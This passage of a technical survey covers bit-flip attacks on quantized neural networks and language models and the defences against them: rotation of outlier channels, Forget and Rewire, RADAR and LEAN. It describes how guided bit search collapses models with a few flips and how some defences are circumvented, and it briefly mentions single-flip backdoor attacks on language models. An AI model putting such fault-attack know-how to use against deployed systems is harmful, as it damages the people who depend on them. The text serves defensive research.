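Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest and most fragile of the three, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward units, called experts. Two flips in two different experts were still enough to damage the whole model. Galil and colleagues suggest that a corrupted token passes its errors to later tokens through attention. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* similarly reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal.

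Forget and Rewire leaves a critical weight's stored value unchanged, so an attacker who ranks weights by stored value would rank it the same as before. The lower gradient would not protect the weight from this attacker, but the smaller activation still would. Tests that use only gradient-based attacks cannot separate these two effects.

Choosing bits by weight size has limits. In floating point, a sign flip turns w into −w, so larger weights change more, but in 8-bit two's complement, a sign flip changes any weight in a layer by the same amount. This may help explain why Wang, Larson and colleagues found that bits chosen by this method were mostly harmless when flipped one at a time in 8-bit models. Of 192 such bits across three models, only one halved accuracy.

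Galil and colleagues also examined existing defences. Weight scaling stores each weight w as cw, where c is a constant, and divides by c when the model runs, which shrinks any error that adds a fixed amount to the stored number. It had no effect on their attack, because flipping the sign of cw gives −cw, and dividing by c gives −w. DeepNcode stores each weight as a longer codeword so that a decoder can correct small errors, but enough flips can turn one valid codeword into another. They also list binarization among the defences their attack circumvents.

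One proposed defence protects the signs of the highest-ranked weights with copies or error-correcting codes. It was tested on image classifiers against progressive bit search limited to ten flips, and the results were reported as relative drops in accuracy.

| Model | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
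| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |

Protecting 1% of the weights nullified the attack on three of the four models Galil and colleagues tried, which shows how concentrated the sensitivity was in those three. They write that it did so on every model, but this is not true of MobileNet-V2. In ResNet-50, protecting 250 weights more than halved the damage.

### Attackers who do not know the weights

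Keeping a model's exact weights secret may not protect it if the model was built from a public one. Wang, Larson and colleagues took the 64 bits that AttentionBreaker's method had selected in Llama-2-7B and flipped the corresponding bits in three vision-language models built on it. Each flip cut accuracy by at least half in all three, although the attacker had never seen those models' weights.

Abumandour and colleagues assume an attacker who knows even less. The attacker shares a machine with the model and knows its architecture, including the shapes of its parameter arrays, but has no access to its weights, gradients or data. The attack targets the small groups of values that quantized models keep at high precision, and it can use a flip in any of their bits. With ideal fault placement, it reduced six small classifiers and four language models to the accuracy of random guessing in 81.5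 to 100% of runs, and the median successful run took at most 24 flips. On a real server, the median accuracy of all ten models ended within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing.

Abumandour and colleagues fine-tuned the six classifiers during the attack, which gave only limited protection. Four still fell to chance accuracy in every run, and the other two fell from above 94% to averages of 16.4% and 24.6%. Limiting the range of activations made no difference, because 8-bit inference already clips them to nearly the same range. Aegis, a defence that uses several exits, raised the median number of flips needed against ResNet-18 only from four to six, because the targeted values feed nearly all of the exits and so make them fail together.

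A defence that spreads sensitivity among the quantized weights doesn't stop this attack, because it doesn't change the values the attack uses. Those values occupy little memory. In the classifiers, quantized weights held up to 99.8% of the parameter bits, so an error-correcting code for the remaining bits would be small.

### Why quantization researchers began to rotate activations

Outlier channels were a problem for quantization long before anyone used rotation against bit flips. Fast integer arithmetic needs both the weights and the activations to be small integers, and the largest activation sets the scale for the activations. With the normalized values of 64 and 0.0064 from the earlier example, the 8-bit scale is 64/127, or about 0.5. Values smaller than about 0.25 round to zero, including those in the other 4,095 channels.

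As a remedy, Yu and colleagues kept the few super weights and massive activations at high precision. SmoothQuant, an earlier remedy, divides each outlier activation channel by a factor and multiplies the corresponding weights by the same factor, which preserves the output but makes the weights harder to quantize. If this increases the layer's largest weight, it also increases how much a bit flip can change any weight in the layer.

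Rotation instead spreads the outlier over all the channels. A rotation is a matrix R that changes a vector's direction but not its length. Multiplying by R and then by its transpose Rᵀ restores the original vector, so a layer can rotate its activations and use weights rotated to match:

XW = (XR)(RᵀW)

The rotation changes the numbers inside the layer but leaves the output the same. A suitable rotation of four channels turns (64, 0, 0, 0) into (32, 32, 32, 32), which has the same length because 64² = 4 × 32². When the outlier is spread over 4,096 channels, it contributes only 1 to each. The scale then falls from 0.5 to about 0.008, which is fine enough to keep much of the information in the small values.

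QuaRot, which Ashkboos and colleagues published in 2024, used such rotations to run language models with 4-bit weights and activations. They designed it for precision, not for resistance to attacks, but shrinking the largest activation also reduces the damage that the worst bit flip can do. In 2026, Liu and Chen tested QuaRot under bit flips alongside a rotation they had designed as a defence.

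## Rotated Robustness, 2026: spreading outlier channels by rotation

Rotated Robustness protects language models against bit flips using rotations like those from quantization research. Like Forget and Rewire, it modifies a trained model without further training. Liu and Chen published it in March 2026 and revised it in November, changing how they build the rotation and replacing the earlier tests with new ones.

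### How one channel caused rare collapses

The November version starts with random faults in OPT-125M, a small language model with about 85 million 8-bit weights in its linear layers. Liu and Chen flipped each bit of these weights with a probability of 3 in 10,000, or about 200,000 flips per trial. In most of the 500 trials, perplexity stayed close to its normal value of about 25. It rose above 100 in 26 trials (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst.

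A collapse after 200,000 flips could come from accumulated damage or from a single flip. To find out which, Liu and Chen took the flips from representative collapsed trials, narrowed them down, and replayed the remaining ones individually in an intact model. Some of these flips were enough to cause a collapse on their own. For example, one sign flip in a feed-forward layer raised perplexity from 25 to about 2,480.

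The critical flips that Rotated Robustness traced all hit weights that multiply input channel 706 of that layer. The channel's activation reaches about 6, while the surrounding channels mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. A flip in a weight on channel 706 can therefore shift the layer's output at least 30 times as far as the same flip in a weight on most of the surrounding channels.

If every collapse came from a single critical bit, a failure rate of 5.2% would imply about 180 such bits among the 680 million in the test. Any one random flip would then have about a one in four million chance of causing a collapse.

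The damage from a flip depends on both the size of the activation and how much the rest of the model relies on the disturbed output. Channel 706 feeds about 3,000 outputs, so at this bit error rate almost one of its sign bits flips per trial on average. Only about one trial in twenty collapses, so the model must survive most of these flips despite the large activation.

Liu and Chen also examined a single point of failure in each of two larger models. One sign flip raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 5.18 to about 21,800, and another raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.13 to about 428,000. Each flipped weight multiplied the channel with the largest peak activation in its layer, out of 4,096 channels in Llama and 3,584 in Qwen. Channel 706 in the smaller model ranked second of 768. These three cases are strong evidence that outliers can create critical weights, but they are too few to show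 that outliers create all of them.

### Rotating the activations and weights together

As in quantization, the rotation Q of the activations and the matching rotation Qᵀ of the weights cancel out, so a linear layer's output stays the same:

Y = XW = X(QQᵀ)W = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The developer computes QᵀW in advance and stores it in place of W. While the model runs, it multiplies the incoming activations by Q.

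The next step is to choose a Q that spreads out an outlier. Suppose a layer has d input channels. Let e be the direction of the outlier channel, a list with a 1 in that channel and 0 everywhere else. Let u be the direction in which all channels are equal, a list with 1/√d in every place. Both lists have length 1, so a mirror halfway between them reflects one onto the other. The matrix for this Householder reflection is

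H = I − 2vvᵀ, with v = (e − u) / ‖e − u‖

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged, and ‖e − u‖ is the length of e − u. The reflection turns an activation of x in the outlier channel into x/√d in every channel. With 4,096 channels, the 6 becomes 6/64, or about 0.094, in each. In the OPT-125M layer, which has 768 channels, it would become about 0.22, close to the normal range of the other channels.

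The sign flip from earlier examples moves a weight by 0.512, so it shifts the output by 3.07 when the activation is 6. After the reflection spreads that activation over 4,096 channels, the same flip shifts the output by 0.048.

The March version applies one such reflection for each channel whose largest activation exceeds a threshold, typically fewer than 1% of the channels. In a wide layer, each reflection spreads one outlier channel over all the channels but barely changes the others. Channels with moderately large activations below the threshold therefore keep nearly all their influence.

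### Mixing the most sensitive channels most widely

The November version mixes every channel to some extent, and the most sensitive ones most. It runs ordinary text through the model, records each channel's largest activation m, and sorts the channels of each layer by this score. A channel counts as highly sensitive if its score exceeds

τ = the largest of μ + 6σ, 2μ and 1

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the layer. In the three layers with the traced failures, the threshold was about 5.5 for OPT-125M, 2.4 for Llama-2-7B and 23 for Qwen2.5-7B. The critical channels scored 7.81, 9.44 and 141. A second threshold, set at a fixed fraction of the first, separates channels of intermediate sensitivity from the rest.

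The method then mixes the channels in rounds. Each round combines pairs of values as follows:

(a, b) → ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

If a is an outlier and b is zero, both results equal a/√2. The next round combines each result with a value from another pair, which leaves a/2 in four channels. After k rounds, the outlier is spread over 2ᵏ channels, and each carries the original value times 2^(−k/2).

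In a layer with 4,096 channels, 12 rounds spread a channel over the whole layer, because 2¹² = 4,096. The factor is then 2⁻⁶, or 1/64, the same as for the full reflection. Highly sensitive channels are assigned all 12 rounds. The least sensitive ones are assigned 5, which spreads them over 32 channels and reduces an isolated value to about 18% of its size. For intermediate channels, the number of rounds is

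k = k_min + (L − k_min) × log(m/τ_low) / log(τ/τ_low), rounded up

where L is the maximum number of rounds, k_min is the minimum and τ_low is the lower threshold. A channel halfway between the thresholds on a logarithmic scale is assigned 5 + 3.5 rounds, rounded up to 9, for a factor of about 0.044. Each round mixes two channels together, so a layer cannot always give every channel exactly the depth its score calls for.

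Mixing in pairs also takes much less computation than multiplying by a full matrix. For one token in this layer, a full rotation matrix would require almost 17 million multiplications, while 12 rounds of pairing produce about 49,000 new values.

The factor 2^(−k/2) is exact only for an isolated outlier. If a and b are both 6, one result is zero and the other is about 8.5, so the peak rises. *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals* (2026) analyses this problem for Hadamard rotations that mix all of a layer's channels. With a fixed rotation, the contributions of several outlier channels can align, and in the worst case the peak grows in proportion to the number of outliers. With 64 equal outliers among 4,096 channels, the highest rotated value could be as large as the original outliers. Reversing the signs of randomly chosen channels before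 mixing makes this alignment unlikely. The typical rotated value in this example is an eighth the size of the original outliers.

### Effects on random and targeted flips

Rotation preserves the sum of the squared activations, so by the earlier formula, the expected squared error from random flips stays the same unless the quantization scale changes.

Rotation can still prevent random collapses because it lowers the largest shift that one flip can cause. At Liu and Chen's bit error rate, an output with 768 inputs has an average of 0.23 flipped sign bits among its weights. Most outputs have none, so a collapse usually depends on how much harm a single flip can do.

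For an isolated outlier, a targeted attack needs at most about √d times as many flips after rotation. With 4,096 channels, 64 sign flips in the right direction shift an output as far as one did before. The real gain can be smaller, because the rotation evens out a layer's inputs but not the importance of its outputs. If the model relies heavily on one output, the weights that feed it remain more sensitive than others.

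Rotation can also shorten the flip step, because it changes the weights as well as the activations. Suppose an output has the weights 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A Hadamard rotation turns them into 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Liu and Chen set each output's quantization scale by its largest weight, so each flip step here becomes a fifth shorter, and the expected squared error from random flips falls by 36%.

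*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses this evening-out of the weights to reduce rounding errors. Rotation does not help every set of weights. For example, four weights of 0.25 become 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, which doubles the flip step. Comparing a rotated model with one that has the same rotation but keeps the original scales would show how much of the protection comes from smaller activations and how much from smaller flip steps.

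### Why the rotated model is not exactly the same

Rotation leaves the output unchanged in exact arithmetic, but the weights are stored as integers, so the rotated weights have to be rounded again. Suppose an output has weights 0.5 and 0.3 and inputs 4 and 0, so it equals 2. One round of mixing turns the weights into about 0.566 and 0.141, and both inputs into about 2.83. With 8-bit storage, the second weight is 31.75 scale units, which rounds to 32, and the output becomes 2.003.

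Such errors are usually small at 8 bits. Ashkboos and colleagues, using a different rotation, found that 8-bit rounding caused no loss in rotated Llama-2 models. In Liu and Chen's March tests, rotation left the perplexity of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B unchanged to two decimal places but raised Llama-3.2-1B's from 9.06 to 9.19. The March paper nonetheless describes the method as truly lossless. The November paper limits that claim to exact arithmetic before quantization.

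### Tests with random faults

In November, Liu and Chen ran 1,000 random-fault trials on each of four language models and saw no failures with rotation. This is a clear improvement for OPT-125M, which had collapsed in 5.2% of trials without a defence. The result is weaker evidence for a model that rarely fails even without a defence.

The March tests show why. They used 2,000 trials per model at the same bit error rate.

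| Model | Defence | Trials with perplexity above 100 | Mean perplexity | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | None | 5.35% | 97.93 | 7,616 |
| OPT-125M | Forget and Rewire | 5.40% | 113.18 | 5,920 |
| OPT-125M | Rotation | 0.10% | 35.32 | 296 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | None | 0.20% | 14.24 | 237 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Forget and Rewire | 0.05% | 13.98 | 168 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Rotation | 0.00% | 13.39 | 20.4 |
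| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 3.15% | 374.99 | 280,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Forget and Rewire | 0.00% | 8.10 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rotation | 0.00% | 5.60 | 6.8 |

An undefended model with a true failure rate of 0.20% would get through 1,000 trials without a failure about one time in seven. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the highest perplexity is more informative. Rotation reduced it from 237 to 20.4, so the damage was mild even in the worst trials.

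On OPT-125M, the March version of rotation failed in two of 2,000 trials. At that rate, a set of 1,000 trials would have no failures more than a third of the time. The lack of failures in November therefore does not show that the revised version is safer against random faults than the March version.

The results for Forget and Rewire changed more. In March, it gave OPT-125M no protection against random faults, but in November it had no failures on any of the four models.

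In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence that rotation makes language models more tolerant of random errors. They studied JARVIS-1, an agent that plays Minecraft. Its planner, a language model with almost 8 billion weights, breaks a task into steps, and a much smaller network carries them out. To imitate the errors of a chip running at low voltage, they flipped random bits in the results of matrix multiplications and left the stored weights intact.

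The planner's most fragile layers were those whose outputs go into normalization. Normalization rescales all the channels together, so one large error can distort every channel. In one example, an error raised the average used for normalization from 5.36 to 9.93. The smaller network had no strong outliers, and similar errors disturbed its normalization much less. At a bit error rate of 2 in 100,000, a Hadamard rotation improved the agent's success rates on two tasks by 43% and 40%. In OPT-125M, by contrast, the outlier did harm by multiplying the error in a weight. Spreading outliers helped in both cases, but the Minecraft success rates do not measure how well rotation protects stored weights.

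### Guided search on eight models

For the targeted tests, Liu and Chen ran progressive bit search on eight language models and stopped after 100 flips. The attacker could read the deployed weights and compute their gradients but did not know the defence's settings. On models defended by rotation, the search therefore worked directly on the rotated weights. Rotation does not leave groups of copied weights that such a search can miss, as Forget and Rewire does.

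Without a defence, perplexity passed 100 after 2 to 18 flips. With Forget and Rewire, it did so within 46 flips on every model. With the revised rotation, some models passed 100 after 79 or 99 flips. The others were still below that perplexity when the search stopped at 100 flips, so the test gives only a lower limit on how many flips this search would need for them.

QuaRot's Hadamard rotation did about as well as the revised method on five of the eight models and failed sooner on the others. The comparison tests what ranking channels by sensitivity contributes, because a Hadamard rotation mixes all channels equally without ranking them. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the rotation itself, and the ranking adds to it on some models. It is unclear why ranking helps, since a full Hadamard rotation spreads an isolated outlier just as widely.

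Perplexity on ordinary text may not reflect how well a model answers questions, so Liu and Chen also replayed the flips while Qwen2.5-7B took three multiple-choice tests. The accuracies after 100 flips were as follows:

| Test | Sensitivity-based rotation | Hadamard rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Four subjects from MMLU | 71.50% | 71.25% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 72% | 73% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 84% | 85% |

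Both versions stayed close to their accuracy before the attack. The undefended model's accuracy fell sharply, and RADAR, which detects changed weights with checksums, and Forget and Rewire preserved only part of it. HellaSwag and PIQA had only 100 questions each, too few to tell the two rotations apart, because an accuracy of 72% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points. The search chose flips that damaged text prediction, so an attacker who chose flips to lower test scores might do more harm with the same number.

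### How the March results differed

In the March version, Liu and Chen tested three models against progressive bit search. They measured perplexity only at certain points in some runs, so the table gives the range within which perplexity first passed 100.

| Model | No defence | Forget and Rewire | RADAR | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3 | 6–10 | 31–40 | 61–70 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4–5 | 6–10 | 81–90 | 31–40 |
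| Qwen2.5-7B | 1–2 | 13–14 | More than 19 | 17–18 |

Rotation was the best of the four defences only on Llama-2-7B. On Llama-3.2-1B, RADAR withstood more than twice as many flips as rotation. After 19 flips on Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity was 5.5 with RADAR and 237 with rotation. These results do not support the March paper's statement that rotation was the only defence that preserved accuracy and reliably protected all three models. In November, the revised rotation method withstood at least as many flips as every other defence on all eight models.

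Qwen2.5-7B shows the largest change. The first version of rotation failed after at most 18 flips, while the revised one kept test accuracy near normal after 100. A likely reason is that the first version left moderately large channels almost untouched, so the search could move on to the weights they multiply, whereas the revised version mixes those channels too. But Liu and Chen also changed other settings between the versions, and even the undefended Qwen2.5-7B had a perplexity of 5.41 in March and 6.13 in November. The improvement may therefore not come entirely from the new rotation.

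In the March results for Qwen2.5-7B with rotation, perplexity rose to 43 after four flips, fell below 8 after six, and later rose past 100. Some flips evidently cancelled part of the damage from earlier ones. The search ranks flips using a small batch of text, so a flip that looks harmful on that batch can reduce the damage on other text.

In another March result, the rotated Llama-2-7B still answered 42.1% of MMLU questions correctly after 100 flips, compared with 45.2% for the undefended model before any attack. This is harder to explain, because 100 flips had raised perplexity to 127,000 in the guided search on the same model. A model with perplexity that high would normally do no better than chance (25%) on multiple-choice questions. The two tests may have used different sets of flips.

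Forget and Rewire also degraded unattacked models more in March than in November, raising perplexity from 5.03 to 8.00 on Llama-2-7B, from 9.06 to 10.12 on Llama-3.2-1B and from 5.41 to 6.56 on Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen argue that protecting a large language model requires aggressive rewiring and that this distorts the trained weights. In November, they rewired a much smaller share of the weights.

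Neither set of results shows how well Forget and Rewire would perform if its developers tuned it for these models. The retest by Rahaman and Bhunia does not either, because they retrained the model in their own pipeline, while Nazari and colleagues designed the method for use without retraining.

### The cost of reproducing one failure

Liu and Chen used the three traced failures to test the defences against an attacker who knows about them. For each defended model, they calculated how many stored bits the attacker would have to change to reproduce the disturbance that a single flip had caused in the undefended model. All the reconstructed faults caused the model to collapse.

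| Model | No defence | Forget and Rewire | RADAR | Sensitivity-based rotation | Hadamard rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1,906 | 2,714 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 2 | 6,133 | 12,341 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 6 | 2 | 12,197 | 12,264 |

The high counts for rotation follow from the equation. If a flip changes the original weights by ΔW, causing the same disturbance in the rotated model requires a change of QᵀΔW, spread over many of the weights that feed the affected output. A sign flip moves one weight by 128 scale units. Reproducing its effect across 4,096 rotated weights requires a change of about 2 units in each, if the scale stays the same. In Llama-2-7B, the reconstruction flipped about three bits in each of 4,095 weights.

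In March, Liu and Chen reported that attacks needed even more flips, 17,877 for the rotated Llama-2-7B and 17,494 for the rotated Qwen2.5-7B, although they counted bits in a floating-point format. They concluded that no attacker could physically make that many flips. However, their own guided search ruined the same two models with at most 70 and 18 flips.

An attacker could use the guided search to flip whichever bits are most harmful in the rotated model. This would be a more efficient way to do damage than making thousands of tiny changes to reproduce one exact disturbance. The number of changes needed to reproduce a failure therefore shows how widely the rotation has spread that fault, not how many flips the model can withstand.

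The November paper accepts this and says the counts are not a lower bound on all attacks. Its results also show that a rotation can make a failure take more changes to reproduce without withstanding more guided flips. In Qwen2.5-7B, reproducing the failure takes twice as many changes with the Hadamard rotation as with the sensitivity-based one, but the Hadamard rotation did not withstand more guided flips on any of the eight models.

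### Storage and speed

In November, Liu and Chen measured the overhead of the revised rotation on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre graphics processor. They ran four models, from OPT-125M to Mistral-Nemo, on eight inputs at a time. Rotation increased storage by 0.097 to 0.584%. Processing prompts of 2,048 tokens took 5.2 to 14.1% longer, and generating each new token took 0.5 to 9.8% longer. The undefended Qwen2.5-7B took 0.91 seconds to process the prompts, so a 14.1% slowdown would add about 0.13 seconds.

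The March version estimated that its few reflections would increase running time by less than 1%, based on the number of arithmetic operations they need. The revised rotation mixes all the channels, and the arithmetic count also leaves out the time a graphics processor spends moving data between operations.

Some rotations add no computation when the model runs. Most language models normalize the hidden state by its root mean square, which rotation does not change. Once the developer moves the learned scaling factor for each channel into the neighbouring weights, rotating the hidden state before normalization gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. Ashkboos and colleagues use this property to build most of their rotation into the stored weights, leaving only a few mixing steps to perform at run time. Xie and colleagues build all of theirs into the weights.

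A rotation based on each layer's own ranking cannot easily use the same method, because the shortcut connections carry one hidden state past all the layers, so every layer would have to use the same rotation. Liu and Chen therefore rotate the activations while the model runs, and they also applied the Hadamard rotation this way in their comparison. If the two rotations protect a model equally well, QuaRot's original arrangement might give similar protection with less delay.

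In the March tests, Forget and Rewire increased running time by up to 500%, far more than Nazari and colleagues had found on smaller models. Its rewiring accesses memory irregularly, which is slow on graphics processors and delays every generated token. Liu and Chen cautioned in November that their measurements do not reproduce the original ones, because the hardware, models and software all differ.

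### What the attacks could not change

Every attack in these tests could flip only the 8-bit weights of linear layers, so the results do not cover faults in the quantization scales, normalization weights, word embeddings or the data that describe the rotation.

Rotation gives no protection against a fault in a scale. The scale multiplies the whole sum for its output, and rotation leaves that sum unchanged apart from rounding. If a flip makes a scale 1,000 times as large, the output also becomes 1,000 times as large, with or without rotation. Liu and Chen point to an attack on vision transformers that changes scales, and note that existing protections are insufficient against such attacks.

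The rotation data give an attacker a new target. The method depends on matching rotations of the activations and weights that cancel each other. A flip in the stored channel order could send activations to the wrong places in the mixing, so the rotations would no longer cancel. On Qwen2.5-7B, which occupies 6.08 gibibytes, the smallest measured storage overhead would be about 6 megabytes. Error correction for this data would take up little space, but the published tests do not include it.

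The tests also measured only general damage to text prediction and question answering. Liu and Chen cite attacks that plant a backdoor with a single flip or change which tools an AI agent uses, but they did not test rotation against them. Binary networks had resisted general damage well but were still easy to backdoor, so the results from guided search may not apply to these attacks.

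## Training networks to have fewer sensitive weights, 2025 and 2026

Forget and Rewire and rotation are both applied to a network that has already been trained. A developer who has the compute for more training can use it to reduce the number of sensitive weights. Hessian-aware training tries to do this by flattening the loss. LEAN, published in October 2026, tries to do it by directly penalizing the estimated damage from sign flips.

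### How much the most sensitive weights account for

Rahaman and Bhunia measured the sensitivity of all 11.2 million weights in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by multiplying each weight's gradient by its flip step. The top 1%, about 112,000 weights, accounted for 19.5% of the total sensitivity. The next 8% accounted for most of the rest, and the remaining 91% contributed little. The most sensitive weight was at least 10,000 times as sensitive as the median weight. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, the top 1% accounted for 9 to 28% of the total.

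Protecting only the top 1% of weights in such a network leaves an attacker with other good targets. If the next 8% of weights hold more than half of the remaining 80.5% of the sensitivity, their average sensitivity is at least a quarter of that of the top 1%.

### Training for a flatter loss

Hessian-aware training adds a penalty on the trace of the Hessian to the training loss, so that the network settles where the loss is flatter. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures along each weight. The second-order formula for the damage from a flip is gΔ + ½hΔ², so lower curvature h should mean less damage.

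The 2025 tests of the method used floating-point networks and counted the weights in which a single bit flip could cause a relative accuracy drop of more than 10%. In the digit classifier with 21,840 weights, where HERO had made almost no difference, the method reduced the number from 10,544 to 8,482. Across five networks, the share of vulnerable weights fell by 6.5 to 12 percentage points, but at least a third of each network's weights remained vulnerable. Against progressive bit search, an ImageNet ResNet-18 withstood 31 flips instead of 13, and a ResNet-50 withstood 29 instead of 11.

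It is unclear why flattening the loss should help with floating-point weights, since most of the harmful flips hit the top exponent bit and move a weight far outside the region that curvature describes. The ordinary and Hessian-aware networks for digits and CIFAR-10 also used different optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates), so part of the gain may come from the optimizer. Computing the trace made each pass through the training data take about nine times as long for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. For ImageNet, the trace was computed only for the last layer, which added about a fifth to the training time.

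Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Hessian-Aware Training for Enhancing DNN Resilience to Bitwise Corruptions in Their Parameters*, the journal version of the work, that other methods of finding a flat loss do not make networks more resilient to bit flips. The best known of these methods, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), shifts the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest and uses the gradient at that point for training.

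The size of the disturbance may be the reason. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) compared SAM with training under random weight noise, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. With test noise of about 2% of the largest weight in each group, the best SAM network reached 79.1% accuracy and the best noise-trained one 77.7%. With noise of about 7%, SAM reached 53.6% and noise training 61.4%. They found that strong SAM perturbations drive training into flat regions where the gradients are too small to make progress. Flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight changes that weight by about 14 times as much as their strongest noise, although the noise disturbs every weight rather than just one.

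When Rahaman and Bhunia applied Hessian-aware training to their own ResNet-18, the share of weights above the original top-1% sensitivity cutoff barely changed, from 1.00% to 1.01%. They point out that earlier robust training changes the sensitivity distribution only as a side effect. Hessian-aware training penalises the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of every weight, so training can lower the trace through millions of ordinary weights without making the top 1% less sensitive. The penalty also ignores the flip step, which is how much a bit flip changes a weight's value.

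In the retest, the network given Hessian-aware training was also about as easy to attack as the ordinary network. It kept 44% accuracy after ten guided flips, against 41% for the ordinary network, and both had 11% after 25. This does not refute the 2025 results, because the retest used only ten epochs (passes through the training data) of Hessian-aware training and did not follow the original training procedure.

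### The two terms of LEAN's penalty

LEAN penalizes each factor of the sensitivity separately:

training loss = L + λ × (P_tail + 100 × P_range)

where L is the ordinary loss and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

The range term, P_range, reduces the flip step. For each layer, it finds the magnitude that 99% of the weights stay below and penalizes the squared amount by which the others exceed it. In the layer used as an example throughout, the largest weight is 0.508 and a sign flip moves any weight by 0.512. If 99% of the weights have magnitudes below 0.254 and training pulls the others down to that size, the scale halves, and a sign flip then moves any weight in the layer by 0.256, even though training had to shrink only 1% of them. Weight clipping, described earlier, also reduces the scale, but the designer picks the limit.

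The tail term acts on the gradients. It is the average sensitivity of the most sensitive 1% of weights:

P_tail = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

where each d is one weight's gradient, without its sign, times its flip step, and k is 1% of the number of weights. To lower this average, training has to know how the gradients themselves respond to changes in the weights. Suppose the loss were simply w₁ × w₂. The gradient for w₁ would then be w₂, so reducing w₂ from 0.5 to 0.4 would make w₁ a fifth less sensitive without changing w₁ at all.

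In a real network, these responses are the entries of the Hessian, and a full Hessian for 11.2 million weights would have about 125 trillion entries. LEAN avoids building it by using double backpropagation, which differentiates the gradient calculation itself and computes only the combination of entries used in the tail term. It does this on every fourth training step and multiplies the term by four when it does. Training then takes about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary fine-tune.

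During the calculation, LEAN treats the flip steps and the membership of the tail as fixed. A training step of size η on the tail term alone therefore changes P_tail by approximately

−η × λ × ‖v‖²

where v lists how fast P_tail changes with each weight. The result can't be positive, so a small enough step does not raise the average sensitivity of the weights currently in the tail. Other weights may move into the tail as a result, so LEAN selects it again each time.

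To measure progress, Rahaman and Bhunia set thresholds at the top 1% and top 9% of sensitivities in the original network, then count how many weights in the retrained network exceed each threshold. If the thresholds were recomputed after retraining, the counts would not change, since 1% of the weights are always in the top 1%.

### How far the tail shrank

Ten epochs with λ between 30 and 100 gave these results. Each entry shows the value before and after.

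| Data and network | Weights above the top threshold | Reduction | Share of total sensitivity in the top 1% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 112,000 → 13,000 | 9 times | 19.5% → 10.8% | 95.1% → 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 235,000 → 18,000 | 13 times | 16.0% → 10.9% | 95.0% → 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 147,000 → 16,000 | 9 times | 28.3% → 17.9% | 92.9% → 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 112,000 → 11,000 | 10 times | 9.1% → 5.1% | 77.2% → 77.1% |
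| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 237,000 → 31,000 | 8 times | 10.2% → 7.1% | 75.9% → 75.4% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 148,000 → 13,000 | 11 times | 18.3% → 8.6% | 72.3% → 72.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 117,000 → 19,000 | 6 times | 11.6% → 6.2% | 69.9% → 69.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 255,000 → 51,000 | 5 times | 14.9% → 9.2% | 80.7% → 80.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 1,383,000 → 199,000 | 7 times | 26.0% → 18.3% | 73.4% → 73.3% |

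LEAN evens out the sensitivity, but by much less than the 5- to 13-fold reduction in the count. If every flip step in a network halved, the count would fall because many weights would drop below the fixed threshold, but the sensitivity would be just as unevenly distributed. Halving every step would not change the share held by the top 1%, which fell by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1 with LEAN.

LEAN spreads sensitivity mainly between layers. Rahaman and Bhunia also computed the share of the top 1% of weights from the gradients alone, leaving out the flip steps. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, LEAN changed this share by only half a percentage point. The improvement therefore came from shorter flip steps in the layers that had contained most of the highly sensitive weights. All the steps within a layer are equal, so shortening them cannot change which of its weights stand out or by how much. Rotation, by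 contrast, evens out the inputs inside each layer.

A larger λ shrinks the tail further, but only to about 0.1% of the weights. It stops there because a layer's flip step can shrink only by the ratio of its largest weight to its 99% level, unless training also clips ordinary weights. In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 this ratio is 1.7, and that layer kept 92% of its highly sensitive weights, while the deep layers lost all of theirs. Four fifths of the weights still above the threshold were in the first layer and the group of layers after it. Accuracy stays within half a point up to λ = 40 but falls at λ = 100, where the ImageNet ResNet-50 loses a full point.

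A developer can also switch the penalty on near the end of normal training. Over the last ten epochs of a 200-epoch run, the penalty reduced the tail only to between 0.25 and 0.50% of the weights, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was already close to zero. Keeping the learning rate at the level used in the separate fine-tune reduced the tail to between 0.04 and 0.14%, but lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.7 points on most networks and by 1.3 points on one.

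### Checking the estimate with real flips

A penalty on gradients may shrink them without making bit flips less harmful, a problem known as gradient masking. To test for this, Rahaman and Bhunia ran the real-flip check described earlier on each version of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. They recorded the average increase in loss for the worst 100 flips they found and for the 1,000 weights that had ranked highest in the original network.

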